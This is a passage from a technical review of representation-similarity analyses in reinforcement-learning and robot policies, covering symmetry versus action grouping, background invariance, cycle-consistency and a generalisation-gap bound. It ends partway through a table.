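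Greater dissimilarity also did not always accompany better performance. With a simulated robot that had to run either forwards or backwards, the standard network's activations differed more between the two tasks than the neuromodulated network's, yet the two networks performed comparably. In the hardest CT-graph, enlarging the standard network to match the neuromodulated network's parameter count did not close the performance gap, so size is an unlikely explanation. That control does not test whether the dissimilarity caused the better performance. The heat maps also have no permutation null, so there is no baseline for how low a score should be when two tasks share nothing.

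### Comparing activations with distances in a maze

*From Memories to Maps* examines whether an agent's activations reflect the layout of the maze. The agent is a transformer, a network that can draw on every earlier item in a sequence of inputs. It receives a record of exploratory moves in an unfamiliar maze and must choose the best move from a given place, without any change to its weights. The mazes are 5 × 5 grids and branching trees with up to 127 places. The agent sees each place as a list of ten random numbers, and every test maze uses new lists. Like a background colour, these lists are irrelevant because replacing them leaves the best moves unchanged.

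*From Memories to Maps* tests a range of values for $\gamma$ in its kernel of maze distances, $\gamma^{D_{ij}}$, and keeps the one that gives the highest overall CKA with the network's layers, which is 0.8 for grids and 0.6 for trees. For places five moves apart, the kernel's entry is 0.33 in a grid and 0.08 in a tree. Choosing $\gamma$ this way favours high scores, and it means that the network's layers are compared with different kernels in grids and trees. Comparisons within one type of maze are safer because they all use the same $\gamma$. In both types, alignment rose as the record of exploration grew longer. In grids, the second of the three layers consistently aligned best.

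The authors have doubts about the trees and suggest that other measures may be more useful for them. When they projected the activations onto two dimensions, the places formed two main branches, a coarse version of the maze. Deleting all information about reward from the record left this branching intact but noticeably changed the alignment score. The kernel specifies a graded distance for every pair of places, so it is poor at detecting a coarse structure with only a few large groups.

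Another of their analyses is more relevant to the question about colour. They correlated activations across 100 test grids, each with its own random lists, once for matching positions and once for different positions. After very little exploration, both correlations were high because the network gave nearly the same activations regardless of position or grid. The correlations diverged as exploration continued, and activations for matching positions remained more similar. Without the comparison between different positions, the high early correlation for matching positions would have looked like insensitivity to the irrelevant lists.

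The same paper also shows how easily one label can be mistaken for another. The researchers assigned each grid position a value that shrinks with each move needed to reach the goal, then trained a linear decoder to predict it. The decoder's average error was as low as 0.04. The error was even lower when they calculated value from straight-line distance instead of the number of moves, although the agent cannot move diagonally. They concluded that the activations probably encode the geometry of the grid, from which a decoder can recover value fairly well.

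### Symmetric states and states with the same best action

Halvagal and colleagues compare two groupings of the same states and ask which one each learning algorithm produces. The first rests on symmetries of the task. A symmetry relabels states and actions in a way that leaves the task as it was. It consists of a map $g_s$ on states and a map $g_a$ on actions such that, for all states $s$ and $s'$ and every action $a$,

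$$P(s, a, s') = P(g_s s,\, g_a a,\, g_s s'), \qquad r(s, a) = r(g_s s,\, g_a a)$$

where $P$ is the probability of reaching $s'$ from $s$ by action $a$, and $r$ is the reward. Merging the states that such maps exchange gives a smaller task whose solution also solves the original. The technical name for the reduction is an MDP homomorphism.

In a two-by-two grid with the goal at the top right, reflection across the diagonal through the goal swaps the top-left and bottom-right cells, and the actions "right" and "up". The two cells are equivalent, since each is one move from the goal, but the best action is "right" in the top-left cell and "up" in the bottom-right one. The second grouping, by best action, would therefore separate them. It would group the bottom-right cell with the bottom-left one, where "up" is also a best action, although the bottom-left cell is two moves from the goal.

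The main experiment uses a labyrinth that neuroscientists built to study navigation in mice. Reaching the goal takes six choices between two branches. The agent sees the labyrinth from above and earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Halvagal and colleagues trained one network with DQN, which predicts the return of each action, and another with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. Both networks had two convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units. The networks differed only in their outputs. The PPO network had an additional output that estimated the value of the current state from the same hidden layers used to choose the action.

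Once both networks solved the task consistently, the researchers recorded the activations of every layer for every state, subtracted the average and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of states. In the DQN network, symmetric states had become much more similar than the average pair, while states with the same best action had low similarity. The PPO network showed the reverse. These patterns held at most depths of the maze, although the overall averages give more weight to deep places because there are more of them.

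The training objectives may explain the difference. DQN has to predict returns, which are the same for symmetric states, while PPO mainly has to choose the right action. PPO's value estimates were less accurate than DQN's, which suggests that the training signal for actions had the most influence on the shared layers. Halvagal and colleagues note that grouping by value coincides with grouping by symmetry in this maze. The experiment therefore can't show whether DQN represents the symmetry itself or only the distance to the goal.

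Both networks chose the best action throughout the maze, so DQN's readout must map distant groups of states to the same action. Someone who saw only the similarity scores might have wrongly concluded that DQN neglected the best action. Behaviour alone would not have revealed any difference between the networks.

### How much of a grouping can overlap explain?

In the labyrinth, 2.4% of all pairs of states are symmetric and 30% share a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric.

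Suppose a layer groups states by label A and by nothing else. Pairs that share A have an average similarity of $a$, and all other pairs have an average of $b$. Let $p$ be the fraction of all pairs that share A, and $q$ the fraction of pairs sharing a second label B that also share A. The average over all pairs is $b + p(a - b)$, and the average over pairs that share B is $b + q(a - b)$. Label B therefore exceeds the overall average by

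$$(q - p)(a - b)$$

even though the layer does not group by B at all.

For a layer that groups only by symmetry, $p$ is 0.024 and $q$ is 0.05, so pairs with the same best action would exceed the average similarity by about 3% of the gap between $a$ and $b$. This supports the paper's claim that overlap cannot account for PPO's grouping by action. The paper also attributes DQN's remaining similarity between same-action states to overlap, but on these figures overlap can explain only a very small rise.

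In a layer that groups states only by best action, $p$ is 0.30 and $q$ is 0.62, so symmetric pairs should exceed the average by 0.32 of the gap, nearly half the 0.70 rise for same-action pairs. But the paper reports that PPO's symmetric pairs stayed close to the overall average, so something besides the best action must be making symmetric states less similar. One possibility is that PPO also groups states by their position in the maze, though the paper does not test this.

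Splitting the pairs by both labels at once would make such effects visible. The published percentages imply the following shares of all pairs:

| | Same best action | Different best action |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Not symmetric | 28.5% | 69.1% |

Comparing the two rows within one column would isolate the effect of symmetry, and comparing the two columns within one row would isolate the effect of the action. Halvagal and colleagues instead average over all symmetric pairs and over all same-action pairs, so both averages include the 1.5% that belong to both groups.

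### Learning objective or training data?

DQN and PPO also differ in the data they learn from. DQN stores past moves and reuses them, including moves by earlier versions of its policy, while PPO does not. Networks trained on different states, or on the same states in different proportions, might organise them differently even if they had the same objective.

To separate the two explanations, Halvagal and colleagues added SARSA(n), an algorithm that predicts returns like DQN but learns from its current policy's moves like PPO. SARSA(n) should resemble PPO if the data caused the difference, and DQN if the objective did. The researchers trained it on a smaller labyrinth with four choices and random starting positions, and retrained the other two algorithms there. SARSA(n) and DQN made symmetric states more similar than average, but PPO did not. States with the same best action were clearly more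 similar in PPO and moderately so in the other two.

This is good evidence that the objective matters, but the researchers also helped SARSA(n) learn by adding a reward based on the distance to the goal, which they mention only for that algorithm. Symmetric places are equally far from the goal, so the added reward may itself have encouraged the network to group them. It can't explain the original result, though, because DQN grouped symmetric states in the larger maze without that reward. The opposite combination, an algorithm that optimises its policy directly but reuses old data, remains untested, and Halvagal and colleagues name SAC as one candidate.

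They also tracked the similarities during training. In both DQN and PPO, all pairs of states first became more alike, and then only the pairs characteristic of each algorithm stayed alike. The characteristic grouping appeared before performance peaked. This order is consistent with the grouping helping the agent learn, but a common cause could explain both the grouping and the improved performance.

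### Cartpole and Pong

Two further environments lack an exact reduction of this kind, so the researchers used mirror images as a partial substitute for symmetric states. In Cartpole, the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart to the left or right. The researchers compared 500 random states with their mirror images. Mirrored states had more similar representations than random pairs only in the DQN network. Grouping by action can't explain this result, because a mirrored state normally requires the opposite push.

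But DQN also grouped states by action. In both networks, states in which the policy chose the same push had high similarity, and states with opposite pushes had negative similarity. The cartpole results therefore confirm that DQN is sensitive to symmetry and PPO is not, but they do not reproduce the labyrinth finding that only PPO grouped states strongly by action.

For Pong, the researchers took trained networks from a public collection. Screens mirrored from top to bottom were slightly more similar than random pairs in the DQN network and no more similar in the PPO network. The researchers suggest that convolutional layers, which look at small patches of the image, may represent a symmetry of the whole screen poorly. PPO's states grouped by action only in the later layers, and most strongly in the part that outputs the action. The best actions in Pong are unknown, so the researchers labelled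 each state with the action the network chose. Some grouping by that label is almost unavoidable near the output, because different actions require different outputs, so it gives little evidence of how the earlier layers represent the game.

### Transfer between Atari games

If DQN represents symmetries that several games share, training on one game might help it on another more than it helps PPO. Halvagal and colleagues tested this with Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong. They trained each network on one game for 10 million steps, replaced its output layer and trained it on a second game for 20 million steps. The table shows how much each network's average final score differed from that of a network trained only on the second game, calculated from the published averages over three runs.

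| First game → second game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | +0.75 | −0.40 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | +1.30 | −0.07 |
| Breakout → Pong | +0.91 | −3.79 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | −5.89 | −4.17 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | +0.02 | −0.55 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | +0.90 | +1.10 |

DQN gained in five of the six cases and PPO in one, but four of DQN's five gains are smaller than the standard deviation of the scores without pretraining, and three runs are few for such noisy scores. DQN lost heavily when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong. The authors attribute this loss to the direction of the symmetry, which is vertical in Space Invaders and horizontal in Pong. Yet Breakout also has vertical symmetry, and DQN gained when it moved from Breakout to Pong.

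When the researchers instead trained on the first game for the full 200 million steps, transfer was neutral or negative. They suspect the networks had by then lost some of their ability to learn. They ran each of these longer tests only once. In another comparison, rotating the images affected DQN's scores less than PPO's.

The authors describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation. As a better test, they propose training PPO with an additional objective that makes symmetric states similar, then checking whether its transfer improves. Until someone runs that experiment, DQN's advantage might come from any of the other differences between the algorithms. The transfer results also involve further training on another game, so they do not measure a fixed policy's generalisation gap on a new background.

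### A language model in the labyrinth

The last experiment uses the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The researchers described a 15-node tree in a prompt, named a goal and a current node, and asked the model to navigate step by step. They numbered the nodes at random so the numbers gave no clue to the layout. They then compared the model's hidden activations for different starting nodes, using six ways of writing the same tree.

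Symmetric nodes always lie at the same depth in the tree, so a model that represented only depth would make them look similar. The researchers therefore also averaged the similarity of all pairs of nodes at equal depth, as a baseline. Symmetric pairs exceeded this baseline when the prompt drew the tree with indentation and lines, and exceeded it by less when the prompt listed the connections in order from the root. When the connections were in random order, symmetric nodes were about as similar as other nodes at the same depth. Nodes with the same best action were similar under every format.

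The depth baseline matters more here than the choice of model. With only the average over all pairs as a baseline, a representation of depth could have been mistaken for a representation of symmetry. It remains uncertain how far the result extends, since it rests on one model and one small tree.

### What overlap does to a comparison of colour and goal

The formula for overlapping labels applies to backgrounds and goals. Suppose there are four background colours and four goal locations, all equally common, and each goal appears on its "own" colour in 70% of its states and on each of the other three in 10%. Two states with the same goal then share a colour with probability $0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.52$, compared with 0.25 for two states chosen at random.

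If a layer groups states by colour alone and contains no other information about the goal, the similarity of same-colour pairs exceeds the overall average by 0.75 of the gap between $a$ and $b$. The similarity of same-goal pairs exceeds it by 0.27 of the gap. A researcher who measured only the goal grouping would find it well above average and might conclude that the layer represents the goal. Similarly, a layer that groups only by goal will seem to group by colour, and the policy may then look as if it had learned an irrelevant feature.

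Comparing same-goal pairs on different colours with pairs that share neither label removes the false effect, because both averages equal $b$ in this example. This comparison works only if the data contain enough goals on unusual colours, just as the coloured cross needed images from outside the shortest routes.

The problem arises in a navigation study by Liu and Borisyuk (2024), *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which trained PPO agents to find an invisible target at the end of a corridor. The agents could take a long route or, in some episodes, a shortcut. When the shortcut was closed, a pink wall blocked it. All other walls were white. The researchers recorded activations from the network's 64-unit memory layer while the agents were still on their way to the corridor.

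They sorted these activations by the route the agent went on to take and measured the distance between the two sets. The distance grew during training, along with the agents' use of the shortcut, although the agents passed through many of the same positions on both routes. This could reflect a grouping by intended route or by colour, because the two coincide almost perfectly once an agent is well trained. Such an agent takes the shortcut when it is open and the long way when it is closed, and it sees pink only when the shortcut is closed.

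Liu and Borisyuk ran two checks. The first used only episodes with an open shortcut, in which no pink wall appears. For the second, they recorded the actions of one agent that took the shortcut about 60% of the time and replayed them to every network, so that all networks received the same inputs at every stage of training. The distance still grew with training in both checks, but the differences between agents that had encountered the open shortcut more or less often in training shrank or disappeared. Changes in behaviour, and therefore in what the agents saw, had evidently contributed to the original scores. Agents on different routes may also face different ways at the same position, so even the replayed activations may partly reflect the current view as well as a plan.

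The overlap also affects Liu and Borisyuk's measure of colour. To find units that respond to the pink wall, they compared each unit's activity in closed and open episodes. The units with the largest differences also separated the two routes best, even in episodes without a pink wall. This may be because units that detect the wall also help with planning. But trained agents take different routes in closed and open episodes, so the comparison may instead have picked out units that respond to the route. Painting the wall white in some closed episodes would separate the two explanations.

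## Robot and control policies: the same scene with a changed appearance

Liu and Borisyuk had trouble separating the effects of the pink wall and the route because agents that saw different walls also behaved differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking one recording of a robot at work, changing the background, lighting or camera angle, and running both versions through the same network. The movements are the same in both, so any difference between the hidden activations must come from the change in appearance.

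### Task pairs and domain pairs

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* applies this idea to vision-language-action (VLA) models, networks that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. It calls a particular appearance, such as one background or one viewpoint, a visual domain. A task pair shows the same stretch of a trajectory in two visual domains, so its members are paired states. A domain pair has the same visual domain throughout, but its members come from different trajectories, in which the robot does different things. The task-domain separation gap is the difference between the two average similarities:

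$$\Delta_{task} = \mathrm{mean}\{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j) : (i,j) \in \mathcal{P}_{task}\} - \mathrm{mean}\{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j) : (i,j) \in \mathcal{P}_{domain}\}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation vector that enters the action head, the readout that produces the movements, $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, and $\mathcal{P}_{task}$ and $\mathcal{P}_{domain}$ are the sets of task pairs and domain pairs. The gap is the same comparison as $A_{goal} - A_{colour}$, with the trajectory replacing the goal and the visual domain replacing the colour. It is positive when activations group by what the robot is doing and negative when they group by appearance.

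The study reports the gap for two policies. Base VLA learns only to imitate demonstrated movements. DILL, the proposed method, first trains two encoders on about 158,000 robot trajectories with artificially altered appearances. The task encoder learns to give similar outputs for task pairs, and the domain encoder learns to do the same for domain pairs. The policy then learns to predict the task encoder's output for the next few frames. Its action head receives this prediction and a second vector for the current image. An additional loss discourages the second vector from carrying the information that the domain encoder captures.

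| Activations | Task pairs | Domain pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base VLA, input to the action head | 0.52 | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| DILL, input to the action head | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| DILL's task encoder | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| DILL's domain encoder | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.60 |

The last two gaps follow from the published averages. All pairs used combinations of task and domain that did not occur in training.

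Neither task pairs nor domain pairs are a good test alone. A collapsed network, which gives the same vector for every input, scores a perfect 1 on task pairs, but it also scores 1 on domain pairs, so its gap is zero. A network that gives every image an unrelated random vector would score about 0 on domain pairs even though it doesn't represent the task.

Collapse to a single vector is a practical risk for methods that pull states together. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) train a planning model to ignore backgrounds in *JEPA-Bisim*. They note that such a collapse would trivially minimise the distances in their loss, so they add a term that keeps the activations spread out. A network could satisfy a simple version of that term by preserving the background, because the pretrained image features they build on vary most along a direction that mainly encodes background and layout. Their version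 therefore requires spread in other directions.

The sign of the gap is more informative than its size. The VLA study computes cosines between normalised vectors but does not mention subtracting their average. Suppose every vector contains the same component, which makes up a share $s$ of its squared length, with the rest at right angles to it. A cosine of $c$ between the remaining parts then becomes $s + (1-s)c$ between the full vectors, so the gap is multiplied by $1-s$ and keeps its sign. The study also gives no average for pairs that share neither trajectory nor domain. If such pairs also averaged 0.55 in DILL, a shared appearance would add nothing to similarity, but if they averaged 0.2, it would still add a lot.

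### Success rates when the camera views change sides

The same study tests behaviour with ten simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. In training, five tasks appear only from viewpoints on the left and the other five only from the right. The test swaps the sides. The instruction still names the task, so the viewpoint should not affect which task the robot carries out. The shortcut degree measures how often the policy instead does a task that was shown from the current viewpoint in training.

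| Policy | Success, training views | Success, midway view | Success, swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base VLA | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| Base VLA with altered training images | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| Same images, predicting ordinary video features | 76% | 24% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without the disentangled current vector | 60% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| DILL without prediction | 50% | 62% | 62% | 3% |
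| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

Base VLA's shortcut degree shows that its actions depend on the viewpoint, and this dependence accounts for most of its failures. It often completes the wrong task, which would not happen so often if the unfamiliar image only disrupted its movements. Its success rate falls by 68 percentage points from training views to swapped views, compared with 8 for DILL.

DILL changes the training images and adds future prediction as well as changing the grouping. The second and third rows show that neither altered images nor future prediction is enough by itself, and the improvement appears only with the task and domain encoders. The study reports a separation gap only for Base VLA and the full method, so readers can't check whether the gap rises with success across the six policies, or whether the altered images alone would have changed the grouping. DILL's training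 also rewards high similarity between task pairs almost directly, so its positive gap mainly confirms that the training worked.

The linear probe results are consistent with the gap. The probes identified the viewpoint, lighting or sensor noise with an average accuracy of 64.4% from Base VLA's activations and 25.4% from DILL's, compared with 21.7% by chance.

The results for backgrounds are less favourable to DILL than those for viewpoints. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the benchmark's scenes, new backgrounds reduced DILL's success rate from 81.6% to 70.0%. Base VLA trained on the same altered images fell from 82.0% to 50.5%, which again supports DILL's training objective. But OpenVLA-OFT, an existing model trained without that objective, fell only from 95.3% to 93.6%. The study does not measure how OpenVLA-OFT groups its states, so the model may be robust to backgrounds with or without a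 positive gap. DILL also succeeded in only 2.9% of trials with varied instructions, a weakness that cannot be detected by comparing pairs that differ in appearance.

On a physical robot arm, the researchers paired red targets with one camera view and blue targets with the other, then swapped the pairing. After the swap, Base VLA followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and DILL in 80.2%. A version that used the task encoder's output for current frames instead of future frames reached 83.3%, so predicting the future was not necessary there either.

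### Ten trajectories on ten background videos

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. The agent trains its policy on the model's predictions, using a compact vector called the latent state instead of images. DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this kind, learns its latent state partly by reconstructing the image, so training favors latent states that include the background.

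VIBES drops the reconstruction. It aims for a bisimulation, which groups states so that those in the same group yield the same rewards under every action and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. VIBES trains the latent state to predict the reward and the next latent state, and compares the predicted next state with the prediction of another network that has access to the full history. To encourage the latent state to discard information, VIBES limits the length of its vector and adds fixed noise. Without these constraints, a latent state that stored the entire history, including the background, would also meet the training requirements.

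For Reacher-easy, a task where a simulated arm must reach a target, the researchers generated 10 trajectories of 100 states and rendered each over 10 background videos. They projected the latent states onto two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The published plots show three trajectories on three backgrounds. The points barely move when only the background changes but shift when the trajectory changes.

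This evidence is visual and has no score, and there is no matching plot for DreamerV3. A score could be computed from the data because every trajectory appears on every background. Each of the 1,000 states gives 45 pairs that differ only in background, and comparing these with pairs that share only the background would give a separation gap.

The researchers also picked 20 random latent states from the training data and displayed each one's five nearest neighbours from other trajectories. The neighbours had different backgrounds and arm colours but similar arm positions relative to the target. Some were rotated versions of the same arrangement, which require the same joint movements. Halvagal and colleagues found a similar grouping of symmetric states in DQN, though here too the researchers judged the match by eye.

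### Counting neighbours with the same background

In the Lift Cube task, a robot arm must lift a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes, which stays fixed during an episode. For each of six training runs, Freed and colleagues recorded 50 episodes and found the five nearest neighbours of every frame, excluding frames from its own episode. On average, 40.9% of the neighbours had the same scene as the original frame for DreamerV3, compared with 8.0% for VIBES. On a second task, Turn Faucet, the averages were 41.0% and 5.6%. Random neighbours would share the scene about 1.1% of the time.

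DreamerV3's figure is more extreme than it looks because, with 50 episodes and 88 scenes, many frames have no possible neighbour with the same scene. If scenes are equally likely and each episode draws one independently, the probability that none of the other 49 episodes has the query's scene is $(87/88)^{49}$, or about 0.57. Even an encoder that grouped frames by scene alone would average only about 43%, and DreamerV3 comes close to that. VIBES is far below it but still at about seven times the chance level on Lift Cube, so its latent state still contains some information about the scene.

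The count does not measure whether VIBES groups frames by task state, which is the other half of the claim. An encoder that produced random vectors would not group frames this way, yet it would score 1.1%, lower than VIBES. The evidence for the grouping comes from images of 20 queries and their neighbours. VIBES's neighbours have similar gripper and cube positions, while DreamerV3's often have the same scene but different positions. The simulator contains the exact positions, so a researcher could also compute how much they differ between each query and its neighbours.

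DreamerV3's latent states grouped strongly by background, but its returns were no lower than those of VIBES. Its average return on Lift Cube was 607, compared with 562 for VIBES, and on Turn Faucet it was 851, compared with 757. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results show that a policy can perform well in familiar scenes while its latent states group almost entirely by background. They do not measure a generalisation gap, because training and evaluation drew on the same 88 scenes. Freed and colleagues suggest that ignoring the background helped VIBES match DreamerV3 with about a third as many parameters. However, DreamerV3 also had about twice as many interactions with the environment, and the two networks differ in design.

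The results for unseen backgrounds come from the Distracting Control Suite, which adds background videos, colour changes and camera movement to simulated control tasks. The evaluation videos did not appear in training.

| Method | Average return, six tasks | Reacher-easy | Walker-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 547 |
| VIBES design with image reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 639 |
| VIBES without the additional history network | 606 | 925 | 556 |
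| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 |

The second and fourth rows compare training objectives within nearly the same design, and VIBES's objective has a clear advantage on average. The design seems to matter too, because the reconstruction version outperforms DreamerV3 in the first two rows. For Reacher-easy, Freed and colleagues propose that other methods may represent the target's location poorly because it changes between episodes and the agent's actions do not affect it. VIBES has to represent the location to predict the reward. Much of its higher return could therefore come from better information about the goal, which has little to do with backgrounds. The paper has no neighbour counts for the reconstruction version and no returns on the training videos, so it does not connect a change in grouping to a change in the generalisation gap.

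Toso and colleagues report the loss of performance but no similarity scores for their trained encoder. In a point-maze task, their baseline succeeded in 80% of trials with the original background and lost an average of 21.5% of that success under five visual changes. Their model, which also uses a bisimulation loss, started at 78% and gained 3.1% on average. It also compresses each image patch from 384 numbers to 32, which may also help it ignore irrelevant detail. The bisimulation loss was evidently not sufficient on its own, because the model lost 29.4%, more than the baseline, when the researchers trained the image encoder from scratch instead of using pretrained features.

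### Cycle-consistency in CoinRun

An earlier measure tests whether the hidden activations of two trajectories line up, without requiring exact pairs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) applied it in *Network Randomization* to CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs right to collect a coin. They trained agents on one level and tested them on the same level with new background styles. Human players supplied the trajectories for the analysis, so all networks received the same frames.

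The cycle-consistency test compares activations from a trajectory $V$ on the familiar background with those from a trajectory $U$ on a new background. For a frame $v_i$ in $V$, the test finds the frame $u_j$ in $U$ with the nearest activations, then the frame $v_k$ in $V$ whose activations are nearest to those of $u_j$. The frame $v_i$ is cycle-consistent if $|i - k| \le 1$, meaning that the search returns to the starting frame or one next to it. The three-way version adds a third trajectory $J$, and the search must return in this way along both $V \to U \to J \to V$ and $V \to J \to U \to V$.

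| Training method | Success, seen | Success, unseen | Two-way consistency | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 34.6% | 18.9% | 4.4% |
| PPO with random colour changes | 100% | 43.1% | 32.2% | 15.6% |
| PPO with randomised inputs | 95.0% | 76.7% | 64.7% | 39.3% |
| Randomised inputs and feature matching | 100% | 78.1% | 67.8% | 43.3% |

Lee and colleagues also show two-dimensional plots in which trajectories from seen and unseen backgrounds overlap for their method and scatter for PPO. The percentages are stronger evidence than the plots, although the paper gives no permutation null. A return frame chosen at random from a 60-frame trajectory would count as consistent about 5% of the time.

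A collapsed representation scores poorly on cycle-consistency, because identical activations give no reliable way back to the starting frame. Like CKA, however, cycle-consistency can miss strong grouping by colour. In the constructed layer with activations $(3c, g_x, g_y)$, the nearest red neighbour of each blue state is the one with the same goal, and the nearest blue neighbour of that red state is the original, so cycle-consistency is perfect even though the states group by colour.

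Across the paper's ten training methods, average two-way consistency and average success under unseen conditions have a correlation of 0.98, or 0.77 without the two methods that randomise inputs. This fits the idea that better alignment helps, but the successful method also changes several other things. During training, it passes most images through a small random network that alters colours and textures, and it redraws that network's weights at every iteration. Feature matching then makes the activations for the original and altered images more similar. At test time, the agent averages its decisions over ten random versions of each image, which also improves its success.

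Lee and colleagues tested feature matching separately. It raised two-way consistency by 3.1 percentage points and success in unseen environments by 1.4, both small compared with the variation between runs. Most of the improvement in both measures therefore came with the randomised inputs, which may help for reasons other than alignment. The researchers also trained an image classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy was 40.3% with ordinary training and 84.4% with their method. This is more direct evidence that randomised inputs can reduce reliance on an irrelevant feature, but it does not show that they do so in CoinRun by aligning trajectories.

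### Policy similarity embeddings on the jumping task

*Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning using Policy Similarity Embeddings* (Agarwal, 2021) describes a method that specifies in advance which states should be grouped together. It trains hidden representations, called policy similarity embeddings, to be close when the best actions are similar both now and in the states that follow. This is stricter than grouping states by the current best action alone. In the jumping task, an agent must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right distance from it. Obstacle position and floor height vary, with 18 combinations for training and 268 for testing.

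UMAP plots show that the method places states at the same distance from the obstacle together, even when they come from different variants. Two alternatives, one of them based on rewards and bisimulation, do not. Agarwal considers this the likely reason for their poor generalisation, but gives no similarity score for the grouping. The success rates come from 100 runs on each of three selections of training variants:

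| Training method | Wide grid | Narrow grid | Random grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | 17.2% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 33.6% | 9.3% | 37.7% |
| Data augmentation | 50.7% | 33.7% | 71.3% |
| Augmentation and bisimulation | 41.4% | 17.4% | 33.4% |
| Augmentation and policy similarity embeddings | 87.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images. The third and fifth rows both use it, so augmentation alone cannot explain the difference between them. However, the embeddings also give the network information about which actions are best in later states, which could improve the policy even if the new grouping were only a by-product. On the narrow grid, the embeddings without augmentation did no better than regularisation. Agarwal's plots do not compare the three grids, so they don't show whether the desired grouping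 failed to form on the narrow grid or formed without helping.

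## Visual control benchmarks: whether distance between states tracks the loss of return

Agarwal's plots suggested that policies generalise better when training brings the right states together, but they did not measure how close the states were. In *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) derive a limit on how much return a policy can lose when a new background or colour moves its hidden activations by a given distance. They also measure that distance for six training methods on the DeepMind Control generalisation benchmark, where policies learn simulated control tasks in a plain scene and then face altered colours or background videos.

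### A bound on the generalisation gap

The argument splits the network in two. The encoder $\phi$ turns an image $s$ into hidden activations, and the readout $\pi$ turns these into an action, here a list of numbers such as the forces at a robot's joints. Let $f(s)$ be the same scene with a changed appearance. The representation deviation is the distance between the two sets of activations, and the policy deviation is the distance between the two actions:

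$$d_{rep}(s) = \|\phi(f(s)) - \phi(s)\|, \qquad d_{pol}(s) = \|\pi(\phi(f(s))) - \pi(\phi(s))\|$$

The bound assumes that the readout and the reward do not respond too steeply. Moving the activations by some distance changes the action by at most $L_\pi$ times that distance, and changing the action changes the reward by at most $L_r$ times as much. If $\varrho$ is the largest representation deviation over all states, and only the appearance changes, then

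$$|J_{train} - J_{test}| \le L_r\, L_\pi\, \varrho\, \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J$ is the discounted return, in which a reward after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, and an episode has $T+1$ steps. The full theorem has further terms for differences in dynamics and starting states, and for the finite number of training episodes.

Each factor corresponds to one step of the proof. The activations move by at most $\varrho$, so the action changes by at most $L_\pi\varrho$ and each reward by at most $L_r L_\pi\varrho$. The fraction accounts for adding these changes up over the episode, and is about 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return also cannot exceed about 100, so the bound is informative only when $L_r L_\pi\varrho$ is below 1.

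The proof also has a gap. It compares the two actions along one fixed sequence of states, but in a real test a different action leads to a different next state. For example, a cart might start at position 0, move by the amount of its action and lose reward in proportion to its distance from 0. Its policy keeps it still on the training background but moves it 0.1 to the right at every step on a new one. The reward does not depend directly on the action, so $L_r = 0$ and the bound is zero. But the cart drifts away from 0 and loses more reward with every step.

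The paper's other assumptions are enough for a repair. One can treat each altered action as a small change in the dynamics, for which the theorem already has a term. This adds the following to the bound:

$$\lambda\, L_a L_\pi\, \varrho \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \frac{\nu^t - 1}{\nu - 1}$$

where $L_a$ limits how strongly an action affects the next state, $\nu$ how fast a difference between two states can grow per step, and $\lambda$ how much such a difference can change the reward. If $\nu$ is above 1, the fraction grows exponentially with $t$, so the corrected bound can be far larger than the published one. It still shrinks to zero with $\varrho$. A policy whose activations do not move at all has no gap from a change of appearance.

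### Why a small distance is not necessary

The upper bound shows that, given its assumptions, a small representation distance is sufficient for a small gap. It does not show that a small distance is necessary, so it does not support Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that the gap "can only be small if the representation distance" is small. The colour-blind readout in the worked example is a counterexample, since the new background changed the activations but none of the moves.

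The remark is based on the claim that $\varrho$ is the only factor in the bound that one can control. Even if this were true, it would not make a small $\varrho$ necessary. The paper's discussion also proposes making the readout less steep, which would reduce another factor, $L_\pi$.

The distance also has no fixed unit. Rescaling the activations and adjusting the readout to match changes $\varrho$ without changing the policy's actions, so representation deviations from two separately trained networks are not directly comparable. Policy deviations are directly comparable because both networks output forces for the same joints.

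### Six methods on the control benchmark

Lyu and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps in the plain scene and recorded trajectories of 1,000 steps. They changed the colours or the background in the recordings, but not the movements, and computed both deviations. They used three of the benchmark's test settings: strongly altered colours, a set of 10 background videos, and a harder set of up to 100 fast-changing videos in which the ground also disappears.

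The paper shows the deviations as bar charts and describes them in words. The table summarises the written description for two tasks: finger-spin, in which a simulated finger spins an object, and walker-walk, in which a two-legged figure walks.

| Method | Main idea | Deviations | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | Randomly altered training images | Generally the largest | Generally the worst |
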